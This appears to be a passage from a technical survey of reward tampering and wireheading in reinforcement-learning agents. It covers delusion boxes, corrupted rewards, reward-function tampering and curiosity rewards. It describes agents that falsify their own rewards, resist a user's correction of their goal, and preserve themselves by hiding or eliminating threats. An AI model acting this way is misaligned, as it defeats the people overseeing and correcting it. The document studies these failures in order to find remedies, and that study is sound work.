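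Designers could deliberately build an agent that violates the second assumption. Cohen says he has designed one, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption. He also describes a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a bad result from doing anything radically new.

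The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would usually lose more by testing than it could gain. But a short horizon doesn't rule out all tampering, because an agent that cares only about the next hour might still spend that hour breaking the clock it uses to know when the hour is over.

The fifth and sixth assumptions concern how much damage the agent can do, and the ambiguity of the reward does not depend on them. The greenhouse robot, for example, could hold its thermometer near the heater without taking over anything. Cohen proposes making the fifth assumption fail by sealing the agent in a room with its operator, letting it act only by displaying text, and having it maximize only the rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but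 it would have no reason to plan for the world outside the room.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Cohen accepts that it fails for a chess program, where "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game, and I am rewarded when that computer records a win". One common method of converting simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the camera hypothesis takes 10 bits more than the box hypothesis, *q* is about 1 in 1,000, and the test in the calculation above takes about 2,400 steps to become worthwhile. If it takes 30 bits more, *q* is about 1 in a billion, and the test takes about 2.5 billion steps to become worthwhile. Even a modest difference in complexity can therefore delay the test indefinitely.

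For an agent that works in the physical world, the camera hypothesis may not be even modestly more complex than the intended one, so complexity may not keep the agent from adopting it. The agent already needs to understand cameras and computers for its job, so the camera hypothesis takes little extra information to describe. In a more realistic case, where a person types in how satisfied they are, the intended hypothesis could easily be the more complex one, because a person's satisfaction is harder to describe than a number on a screen.

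Designers might try to create the bias by example. They could cover the camera themselves, show the agent a false number, and press a button that means "this reward does not count". The agent can then amend its hypothesis to "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This fits all the data and is only slightly longer. Cohen leaves open whether enough such examples could make the camera hypothesis too complex for an agent to take seriously, and says he would like other researchers to look into it.

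### When any reward may be false

In the camera argument, the agent's trouble comes from trying to maximise the signal. One might hope that an agent trying to maximise the true reward would do better, but Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that this is not enough. Among their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They write R(s) for the true reward in a state *s*, a number from 0 to 1, and R̂(s) for the reward that the agent observes there. A corruption function Cₛ connects the two:

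R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. An agent's performance is measured by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the facts from the start.

Their first theorem covers an agent that cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Every world then has a counterpart in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s), and the corruption function reverses the true reward before acting as it did in the original world. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the greenhouse, one world has an accurate thermometer and a grower who wants the air in range, while the other has a grower who wants it out of range and a device that reports the opposite of the truth.

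If the agent collects a true reward of G over *t* steps in the first world, it collects *t* − G in the second. Let M and m be the most and the least that any agent could collect in the first world. The agent's regret there is M − G. The best possible total in the second world is *t* − m, so the regret there is (*t* − m) − (*t* − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them must be half that or more. For example, a greenhouse robot that collects 90 out of a possible 100 in the first world has a regret of 10 there and 90 in the second. Collecting 50 in each would minimise the larger of the two regrets. In general, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half the largest regret that any agent could have.

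The theorem assumes that observed reward has no known connection to true reward, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is not surprising that an agent cannot learn from such a signal. They then consider a much easier problem, in which the designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption, only a few of the others are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can always reach any state and stay there. They still construct a set of worlds with these features in which an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do almost as badly as possible. With ten risky states, it receives a reward of 0.1 per step when it could have received 1.

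The agent fails because it visits every state, notes the reward it observes in each, and settles on the state that looks best, while the set also contains a world with exactly the same observed rewards in which that state is bad. This is a worst case, and an agent might do better in practice. But because the shower gives a false reward of 1, an agent that searches hard for high rewards is more likely to find it than by chance.

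### Reports from other places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot can therefore learn the value of standing in the shower only while it is there, and no observation from another state can contradict what it learns there. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

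Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, and at most one of them distorts the reports the robot receives there. True rewards are either 0 or 1. In the table, (0, 1) means 0 for the first room and 1 for the second.

| Feedback | Reported in room 1 | Reported in room 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

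Either report could be false with ordinary feedback, but with decoupled feedback the reports agree. They could then be wrong only if both rooms distorted them, and the robot's information rules that out.

In general, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward when it can observe each one either from a state that is guaranteed safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With one corrupt state, three states are enough, because at least two of the three reports are true and the agent can trust the majority. Stories can meet this condition, since an agent may hear about a situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the laboratory can also meet it. Watching a human supervisor act often doesn't, because the supervisor's choices mostly reveal the value of states near the current one. The robot with the broken sensor could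 instead ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

This is close to Dretske's point about animals with several ways of detecting a predator. When those ways fail independently, their agreement probably indicates the distant object. The proof also requires that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report describes. If every storyteller shares the same mistaken belief about showers, a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

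Richer data also helps only if the agent's goal is the true reward. A robot whose goal is to maximize its sensor reading could learn from the person in the kitchen that the shower reward is false and still keep standing in the shower.

When richer data is not available, Everitt and colleagues suggest weakening the agent's optimisation. A quantilising agent finds many states with high observed reward and picks one at random. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, and the other easy conditions hold, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The robot would then be unlikely to choose the shower, although it would still not detect that the shower reward was false.

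### Reward as evidence of value

Treating reward as evidence about something else is the main reply to the camera argument. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a version of it before the theorems on corrupted rewards. In value reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise an unknown utility function *u*, which assigns a value to each state of the world, and uses its rewards to learn what *u* is. It has two sets of beliefs. B describes which states its actions will lead to and which rewards it will then receive. C gives the probability of each candidate utility function. The value of an action *a* is

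V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions. Working from right to left, the agent asks how good the state would be according to *u*, how probable *u* would be after the reward *r*, and how probable that reward and state are if it takes the action.

This agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. It treats every reward as the true utility of the state, so after receiving *r* in state *s* it keeps only the utility functions that assign *r* to *s*. The expected utility of *s* is then *r*, whatever the state is like.

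Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with a chess agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and can also alter its reward sensor. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one in which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both. The agent treats reward as evidence about which function is correct. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the reward it receives will fit only the second function, and it will become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, so it tampers with the evidence to arrive at a goal that is easier to satisfy.

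To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions for which its two sets of beliefs agree about the reward, so that B(r | s) = C(r | s) in every state the action might lead to. With the sensor fixed at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1. According to C, the lost position deserves a reward of 1 with a probability of only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

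V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Losing is now worth −1/3 and the neutral position 0. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action for what it expects to learn about *u* from it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. You should change your mind about whether you have milk when you see it there, not when you decide to look.

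They also tested the idea in a toy world of 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions. The ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. The restricted agent chose among the permitted states, which under most settings were only those with a working sensor. Its beliefs about utility came from two states where the sensor was known to work, much like the guaranteed safe states in the later theorems.

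The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it. The sun on the greenhouse thermometer breaks this assumption without any action by the robot, which would take the false reading as evidence that the grower likes cold air. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their agent might corrupt its reward by accident, or that somebody else might corrupt it, but they argue that accidents are unlikely in most realistic situations. That seems optimistic for a sensor in a greenhouse.

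In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx reaches a similar view by studying natural minds. He asks what in people and animals corresponds to reward in reinforcement learning. This reward must be simple enough for innate signals to carry, and it must also be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. If reward is the innate signal from food or pain, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, then acquiring a new goal looks like learning, which would already need its own target.

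De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind aims at a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it. He compares this to perceiving distance. A signal from the retina changes your estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Other information can also change an estimate of value, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. On this account, a reward the agent manufactures is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. He concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead.

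In the chess example, Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent also treats reward as evidence, but it wireheads because its beliefs about utility ignore the state of the sensor. If it understood that a sensor fixed at 1 gives a reward of 1 under either utility function, the reward would leave its beliefs at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing on purpose would then be worth −1/3, even without a special restriction. Everitt and Hutter thought that building this understanding into the agent would probably solve the problem directly, but feared that designers could not specify it correctly in most settings.

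De Font-Reaulx gives conditions under which two kinds of agent will learn the true basic value. An agent that uses Bayes' rule will learn it if its model is well specified and its evidence is not systematically misleading. An agent that only nudges its estimates towards each signal, as in the learning rule for V(h) given earlier, will learn it if the signal is right on average. His example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. Keramati and Gutkin's proof likewise required the taste of a drink to be right on average, and saccharin violated that condition. Only the Bayesian agent is protected against wireheading, because the simpler agent has no model of where its signals come from and so cannot discount a manufactured reward.

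Even that agent may not be aiming at anything in the world. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation. He imagines a man, Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and points out that this could fully explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. This is a reasonable account of human motivation, but the grower needs the hidden quantity to be the air temperature.

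An agent that treats reward as evidence must therefore start with some belief about what the reward is evidence of. Cohen and colleagues' result covers any agent whose observations inform it about its goal, including this one. If the agent is free to suppose that its goal is the reward itself, no later reward will prove it wrong. It can take the air's temperature as its goal only if its initial beliefs tie the thermometer's readings to the air so firmly that no experiment with the thermometer would overturn them. Cohen and colleagues' third assumption is that the agent has no such strong bias.

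## Agents that can alter their own inputs

Cohen and colleagues' agent has to discover that its reward comes from the camera and then gain control of what the camera sees. Which agents would use that control if they had it from the start, and does it matter whether their reward is physical or cognitive? Two psychologists gave a rat similar control long before computer scientists took up this question.

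### Rats with a pedal

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University were sending brief electric shocks into the brain of a rat in an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. He then repeated the shocks only there, and became convinced that he had made a real discovery. Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that current in certain parts of the brain acts as a reward.

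*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the experiments that followed, in which rats gave themselves the shocks by stepping on a pedal. With the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal was next to the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding spot, the rate rose to at least 200 in the first hour, and in some regions it reached 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet to reach a pedal, and they endured more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

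Olds wondered at first whether the rats were seeking the current or had merely developed a compulsion in a small box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. From the second day on, the rats began that run having felt no current since the day before, so they must have been running towards something they had learned to expect.

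Some electrodes had a weaker effect. One rat with an electrode further forward in the brain pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. The current met no bodily need in either case, which Olds took as evidence against the classical theory that reward is always the reduction of a drive such as hunger. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, a reward computed from the real change in the rat's bodily state would have been zero.

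In 1969 the science-fiction writer Larry Niven wrote about people addicted to a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. AI researchers later adopted the word wireheading for agents that drive up their own reward signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the idea back to Olds and Milner's rats. The rats needed an experimenter to install the wire, and they learned what the pedal did by stepping on it. An agent that can plan could in principle look for a way to trigger its own reward, or build one.

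### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered ideal planning agents that can rewrite everything they observe. They based these agents on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that takes every computable environment into account. Each possible environment is a program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent first gives each program a weight ρ(q), its prior belief that *q* is the true environment. After a history *h*, it keeps only the programs that would have produced *h*, and ρ(h) is their total weight.

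Two more functions complete the agent. The utility function u(h) says how good things are at the end of the history *h*, on a scale from 0 to 1 for most of the agents below. The horizon function w(t, k) says how much the utility at a future step *k* counts when the agent is choosing at step *t*. The agent then chooses its action by three equations:

aₜ = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) vₜ(hao)

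vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here *ha* is the history *h* followed by the action *a*, *hao* adds the observation *o* that comes next, and |h| is the length of the history. The first equation selects the action with the highest value. The second defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The third defines the value of reaching a history as its own weighted utility plus the value of the best action from there. Applying the last two equations repeatedly covers every possible future up to the horizon. No computer could do this in full, but Ring and Orseau use such an agent because only an incomputable one can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of real agents.

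They then divide the environment in two. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense, and its output is an observation oₜᵉ. Before this observation reaches the agent, it passes through the delusion box, a function *d* from observations to observations. The agent chooses the function as part of its action:

aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aₜᵉ⟩ and oₜ = dₜ(oₜᵉ)

The action aₜᵉ goes to the inner environment and the program dₜ goes to the box. At the start the box passes every observation through unchanged. The greenhouse robot might open the vent and, in the same step, program the box to report 20 °C whatever the thermometer reads.

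The agent does not know at first that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box probable enough for each of their arguments. They also assume that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box, so nothing in the world reacts to the deception.

### Four agents with a box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions. They call the first one the reinforcement-learning agent.

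| Agent | Utility at each step | Which future steps count | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Every step up to *m* steps ahead, equally | Physical |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, but each counts half as much as the one before | Physical |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | Every step up to *m* steps ahead, equally | Epistemic |
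| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent rules out more environments | Only the step exactly *m* steps ahead | Epistemic |

The goal-seeker's reward is physical because it depends on the observations that the agent has received, not on what the agent concludes from them.

For the reward-seeker, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be its probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P* per step, even if the agent would get nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

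P > P·r + (1 − P)

which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r). If the agent expects 0.5 per step from honest work, it will use the box once *P* exceeds about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. An agent that is doing well has less to gain, so it has to be surer.

These thresholds are upper limits because they rest on the worst possible assumptions about the attempt. A real agent could try the box for one step and see what happens. Suppose it has 100 steps left, earns 0.9 per step honestly whether or not there is a box, and loses one step's reward if the attempt fails. Honest work yields 90 in total, while an attempt yields 100 if the box exists and 89.1 if it doesn't, so an attempt has the higher expected reward when *P* is above about 8 per cent.

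An agent that already knows it can tamper will do so at any discount factor γ. Africa and Ting prove this for an agent that always has an action that sets its observed reward to the maximum of 1, while honest actions bring at most a lower reward r_task. Tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Taking one honest action first and then acting optimally is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward will tamper. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a grid with one tile that replaces every later reward with the largest integer the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The demonstration illustrates the logic, but because the tile was built into the grid, it can't show how often an agent would find a way to tamper elsewhere.

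The goal-seeker also uses the box, but for a different reason. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If it needs *l* steps to reach the goal in the world, and the box could show it a satisfying series of observations in *n* steps, it will use the box whenever P > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ, and possibly at lower values of P. For example, if the goal is to see a ripe tomato, and growing one takes ten steps while displaying one takes three, the threshold is 1 in 128. So when a goal takes much longer to reach in the world than to display, even an agent that thinks the box very unlikely may use it.

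The reward-seeker needs to falsify only its reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it continues to see the world accurately, while the goal-seeker has to replace its view of the world with a false one. Ring and Orseau find the goal-seeker closer to a human drug user, since the reward-seeker keeps its information and its ability to reason.

### Easy predictions and new information

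The prediction-seeker can exploit the box even though its reward is epistemic. It cannot simply write itself a higher number, because it has to predict its observations correctly, but it can use the box to choose observations that are easy to predict, such as a blank image at every step.

The agent will also learn about the box early. A predictor of this kind makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes before it settles on an environment *q* with prior weight ρ(*q*), because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the exact greenhouse has a prior weight of one in a million, learning it will take about 20 mistakes. The broader hypothesis that the world contains a delusion box covers many environments, including the true one. If their total weight is one in a thousand, the agent will reach that conclusion after about ten mistakes. It will then set the box to something predictable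 and never need to learn the rest, since observing the greenhouse further could only lead to more mistakes.

The knowledge-seeker gains no utility by programming its delusion box to show a blank image. For example, it might be trying to work out which of four equally probable greenhouses it is in. The greenhouses all have a delusion box and differ only in how the heater works. All four would produce the same blank image, so the agent rules none of them out and ρ(h) stays at 1. A genuine thermometer reading that only two of the four would produce cuts ρ(h) to 0.5 and raises the agent's utility from −1 to −0.5. More generally, only observations of the inner environment can bring ρ(h) below the total weight of the environments that contain a box, because the box's output can never do so.

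Ring and Orseau claim that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, which does not rule out occasional use. They argue this for an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and expect a learning agent to behave in much the same way. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), writes that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the world to the box if the agent cannot predict the environment and the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability. A box that produced true noise would be an endless source of surprise, and practical curiosity methods have trouble with such sources.

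Two agents with physical rewards use the box, as does one of the two with epistemic rewards, so neither kind of reward is safe as a class. Safety depends on whether the agent can produce the input that its reward function scores highest. It can produce a reward of 1, a picture of a ripe tomato or a predictable blank, but it cannot write a program that gives it new information about the world.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended. But this is true only if the designers wanted knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot's reward depends on the world, but not on the part the grower cares about, so the robot would not prefer air at 20 °C to air at 45 °C.

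### Agents that something can rewrite

Up to this point nothing could change or destroy the agent, so it had nothing to lose by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau then move the agent's program into the inner environment, where the world can read and rewrite it. At each step the world returns the program the agent will run next. An agent can now cease to exist, in the sense that another program replaces it.

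For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves just like it. Their argument covers a simple case in which the agent's program can be only the original reward-seeker or a simpleton that takes the same action forever and sets the box to show a reward of 0. While the original program is running, an optimal agent has the box show the maximum reward of 1. If the simpleton has taken over, the reward is 0. The reward-seeker's utility is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's is. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

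The case also assumes that the agent can set its reward to 1 and still receive full information about the inner environment. Such an agent has a strong reason to watch the world closely. The plants would no longer matter to the greenhouse robot, but the grower still would, because the grower might reprogram it. Cohen and colleagues' agent guards its camera for the same reason.

But a survival agent may not explore much. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it will never take that action again. If the danger later disappears, the agent will never find out. A reward-seeker that behaves like a survival agent would presumably explore just as little.

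The other agents fit the pattern less neatly:

- The prediction-seeker also needs to keep its own program running, but it has to blind itself to collect its reward. To notice threats it must look at the world, and looking brings prediction errors.
- The goal-seeker might first make itself safe and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal in the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, by negotiating or by eliminating threats.
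- The knowledge-seeker tries to survive because a simpleton learns nothing. But survival alone does not satisfy it, since an intact agent can still go a long time without a surprise.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements", support them with "arguments", and mostly avoid the words theorem and proof. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), agrees that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs, although they are written formally. The box is an extreme case because it takes no resources to use, works at once, can show anything, and provokes no reaction. The survival argument adds an infinitely fast device that runs the agent's program and a world that can replace that program with only one alternative. Relaxing these assumptions would change the thresholds and might lead some agents to act on the world instead of using the box, but an input that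 the agent can make for itself would still differ from one that it has to get from the world.

### A button that should not have paid

The agents in these arguments tamper because it is the best plan for the reward they have. A program that learns by trial and error can also end up tampering instead of doing its task, even when tampering alone is a bad plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with a reward modelled on Keramati and Gutkin's. The program has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It has three simulated needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and can grow to 1. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the program earns a reward whenever the drive falls, plus a task reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that resets all three needs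 to zero.

The rewards from a falling drive cannot total more than the starting drive, by the same sum that Keramati and Gutkin used. Here the starting drive is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and pressing the button on the first step earns all of it as reward. An episode that doesn't reach the goal therefore cannot earn more than 0.75, however often the program presses the button. Metoyer found that pressing once or twice and also reaching the goal would earn at least 1.46 on each of 200 layouts, so the reward function clearly favours finishing the task.

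PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned the first task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid task, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 per press, PPO learned the first task in every run.

These programs may not resemble the rats. The ones with the button kept choosing almost at random among their seven actions, so they would have pressed it about once in seven steps even without any attraction to it. They may have learned little, rather than learned to seek the button. Still, the button did more than cancel the help that the needs gave. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs learned the task from the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did with the needs and the button added. The results come from one algorithm in small grids, and Metoyer worked out the best plans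 only after the experiments. But the results do show that capping the reward available from tampering is not enough by itself to keep a learner on its task.

### Changing the reward function

Metoyer's button changes the needs that the reward function reads, but an agent might instead rewrite the function itself. The greenhouse robot, for example, could edit the rule "1 if the thermometer reads between 18 and 22" so that every reading earns 1. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this reward function tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could potentially use the bug to set its own score.

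Their main example is a grid in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two numbers, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, determine the reward at each step *t*:

Rₜ = Θ_diamond,ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,ₜ × (rocks in the goal area)

Each number is either +1 or −1. Because of a mistake, the agent starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If it walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own tile, and standing on that tile flips the number's sign. The agent does what the designers intended if it stays off those two tiles and does not walk around the user to avoid the correction.

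A standard agent maximises the rewards it will receive, whichever function produces them. It steps on the diamond tile, which sets both numbers to +1. It also avoids the user and pushes everything into the goal area.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, when he was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. When such an agent makes a plan at step *k*, it scores every future state with the reward function it has at step *k*. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Writing Sₜ for the state at step *t* and Θₜ for the two numbers at that step, the change is from

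Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The agent now gains nothing by flipping the diamond number, because its present function will still count each diamond as −1. Similarly, a person who cares about their children can decline a pill that would make them care only about stamps, because they judge life after the pill by what they care about now, no matter how satisfied they would be with the stamps.

This leaves open what the agent expects its later self to do. At each step it plans with the reward function it has at that time, so a change of function can lead it to undo its own work, pushing rocks in and later clearing them out. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of handling this. The first agent foresees that a changed function would lead it to act in ways that are worse by its present standards, so it protects the function. It avoids the user as well as the two tiles, and collects rocks. The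 second agent plans as if its present function would control all its later actions, so it neither seeks nor avoids correction. The user's tile is next to its starting point, on the direct route to the stones, so it walks over the tile, receives the right function and collects diamonds.

The table gives invented totals for a grid with one diamond and two rocks, assuming the goal area has room for all three and each agent finishes its work.

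| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects | Reward it receives per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond number and avoids the user | Rocks and the diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Protects its current function | Avoids the user and both tiles | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores future changes | Nothing, so the user corrects it | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

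The protective agent doesn't tamper to get easier rewards, but by the user's standard it does worse than the agent that does tamper, because it stops the only person who could correct its mistaken goal from doing so. If its function had been right from the start, the same behaviour would have been useful, since it would also have protected the function from accidents and vandals. Which design is better depends on whether the initial function or the later change is more likely to be wrong.

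### Why ignoring the change works

Everitt and colleagues explain the difference by tracing cause and effect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if its action affects that thing and that thing affects the rewards it is planning for. The standard agent's action can change the reward function, which sets the reward. The protective agent's action can also change the function, but this affects the planned reward by changing the agent's next action and therefore where the stones end up, which the agent scores with its present function. The agent that ignores changes has no such chain. It plans as though it will choose all its later actions using its present function, so a future function has no effect on the rewards it counts.

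The method can rule out a reason to tamper but can't confirm one, because a chain may exist without having any effect. It also depends on assumptions that may fail outside the grid, and Everitt and colleagues list three of them.

The first is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A second robot might share the greenhouse's power supply and be able to read the first robot's reward function. If the second robot gives up power only to robots that value its work, the first has a reason to change its reward function to value that work.

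The second assumption is that the function carries no information about how the world will develop. This would fail if the user's changes to the function revealed, for example, which part of the grid was about to flood. The protective agent might then provoke the user into changing the function to find out where the flood would be.

The third condition is that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is currently in place. A reward function that gave extra points for having a generous reward function later would break this condition.

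The claim that the protective agent's only possible interest in its function is to preserve it requires all three. The claim that the other agent has no reason to influence its function requires only the first and the third, because that agent plans as though it will never observe the later functions. It has no reason to step on the tiles or to avoid them, so it could walk over one by accident on its way to a stone. The good result in the grid is partly due to the positions of the user and the tiles.

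Ordinary learning algorithms may already lean towards one design or the other. Some variants of the SARSA algorithm estimate an action's value from what the agent actually does next, including anything it does after a change, so they may tend towards protection. Q-learning estimates it from the best action available next, and may tend to ignore changes. Everitt and colleagues draw this from earlier analyses and offer it only as a suggestion.

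Agents can also be designed to expect correction and plan for it. One such agent tries to maximise the intended reward function but is uncertain what it is, so it treats whatever the user does as evidence. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. This approach is close to value reinforcement learning and has a similar weakness, because the designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If they get that wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Another agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Both agents have a reason to learn more about the user's wishes, which is usually welcome but could lead them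 to interrogate the user by force.

None of this stops an agent from using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker judges every future by one fixed goal, but it still uses the box because that goal depends only on its observations. Everitt and colleagues treat this tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem. One of their remedies is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs instead of its observations.

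## Rewards for predicting and learning

Designers mostly use cognitive rewards to solve a simpler problem than tampering. The reward for a task may come so rarely that an agent exploring at random never receives it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms where its only reward was +1 for reaching the last room, and it did not get there in any trial. When they added a curiosity reward, the agent typically learned to get there every time. The added reward was epistemic, because it depended on how well the agent predicted what it would see. Researchers have tried several rewards of this sort, and small differences between them lead agents to seek very different things.

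### Surprise, progress, information and control

Suppose the greenhouse robot can choose between two experiments. The first is to switch on a heater that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to be working or broken. A working heater always warms the air and a broken one never does. The second is to look at a television whose screen is black or white at random, with equal probability.

The simplest epistemic reward is prediction error. One measure of it is surprisal:

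r = −log₂ p(o | h, a)

Here p(o | h, a) is the probability that the robot's model gave to the observation the robot then received. An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. An agent with this reward seeks whatever it predicts badly. The robot gets 1 bit the first time it does each experiment. After that, it gets nothing from the heater, because it knows what the heater will do, but it gets 1 bit every time it looks at the television while the television is on.

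In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. Learning progress is

r = e_before − e_after

where the two terms are the model's errors on the same kind of observation before and after its latest update. The first heater test cuts the error from 1 bit to 0 and earns 1 bit. The television earns nothing, since the error is 1 bit before and after. An agent with this reward seeks activities at which it is getting better, and it leaves them once it has mastered them or stopped improving. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built a robot dog along these lines in 2007. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, it moved its attention to more and more difficult situations.

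Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about some unknown θ, such as whether the heater works:

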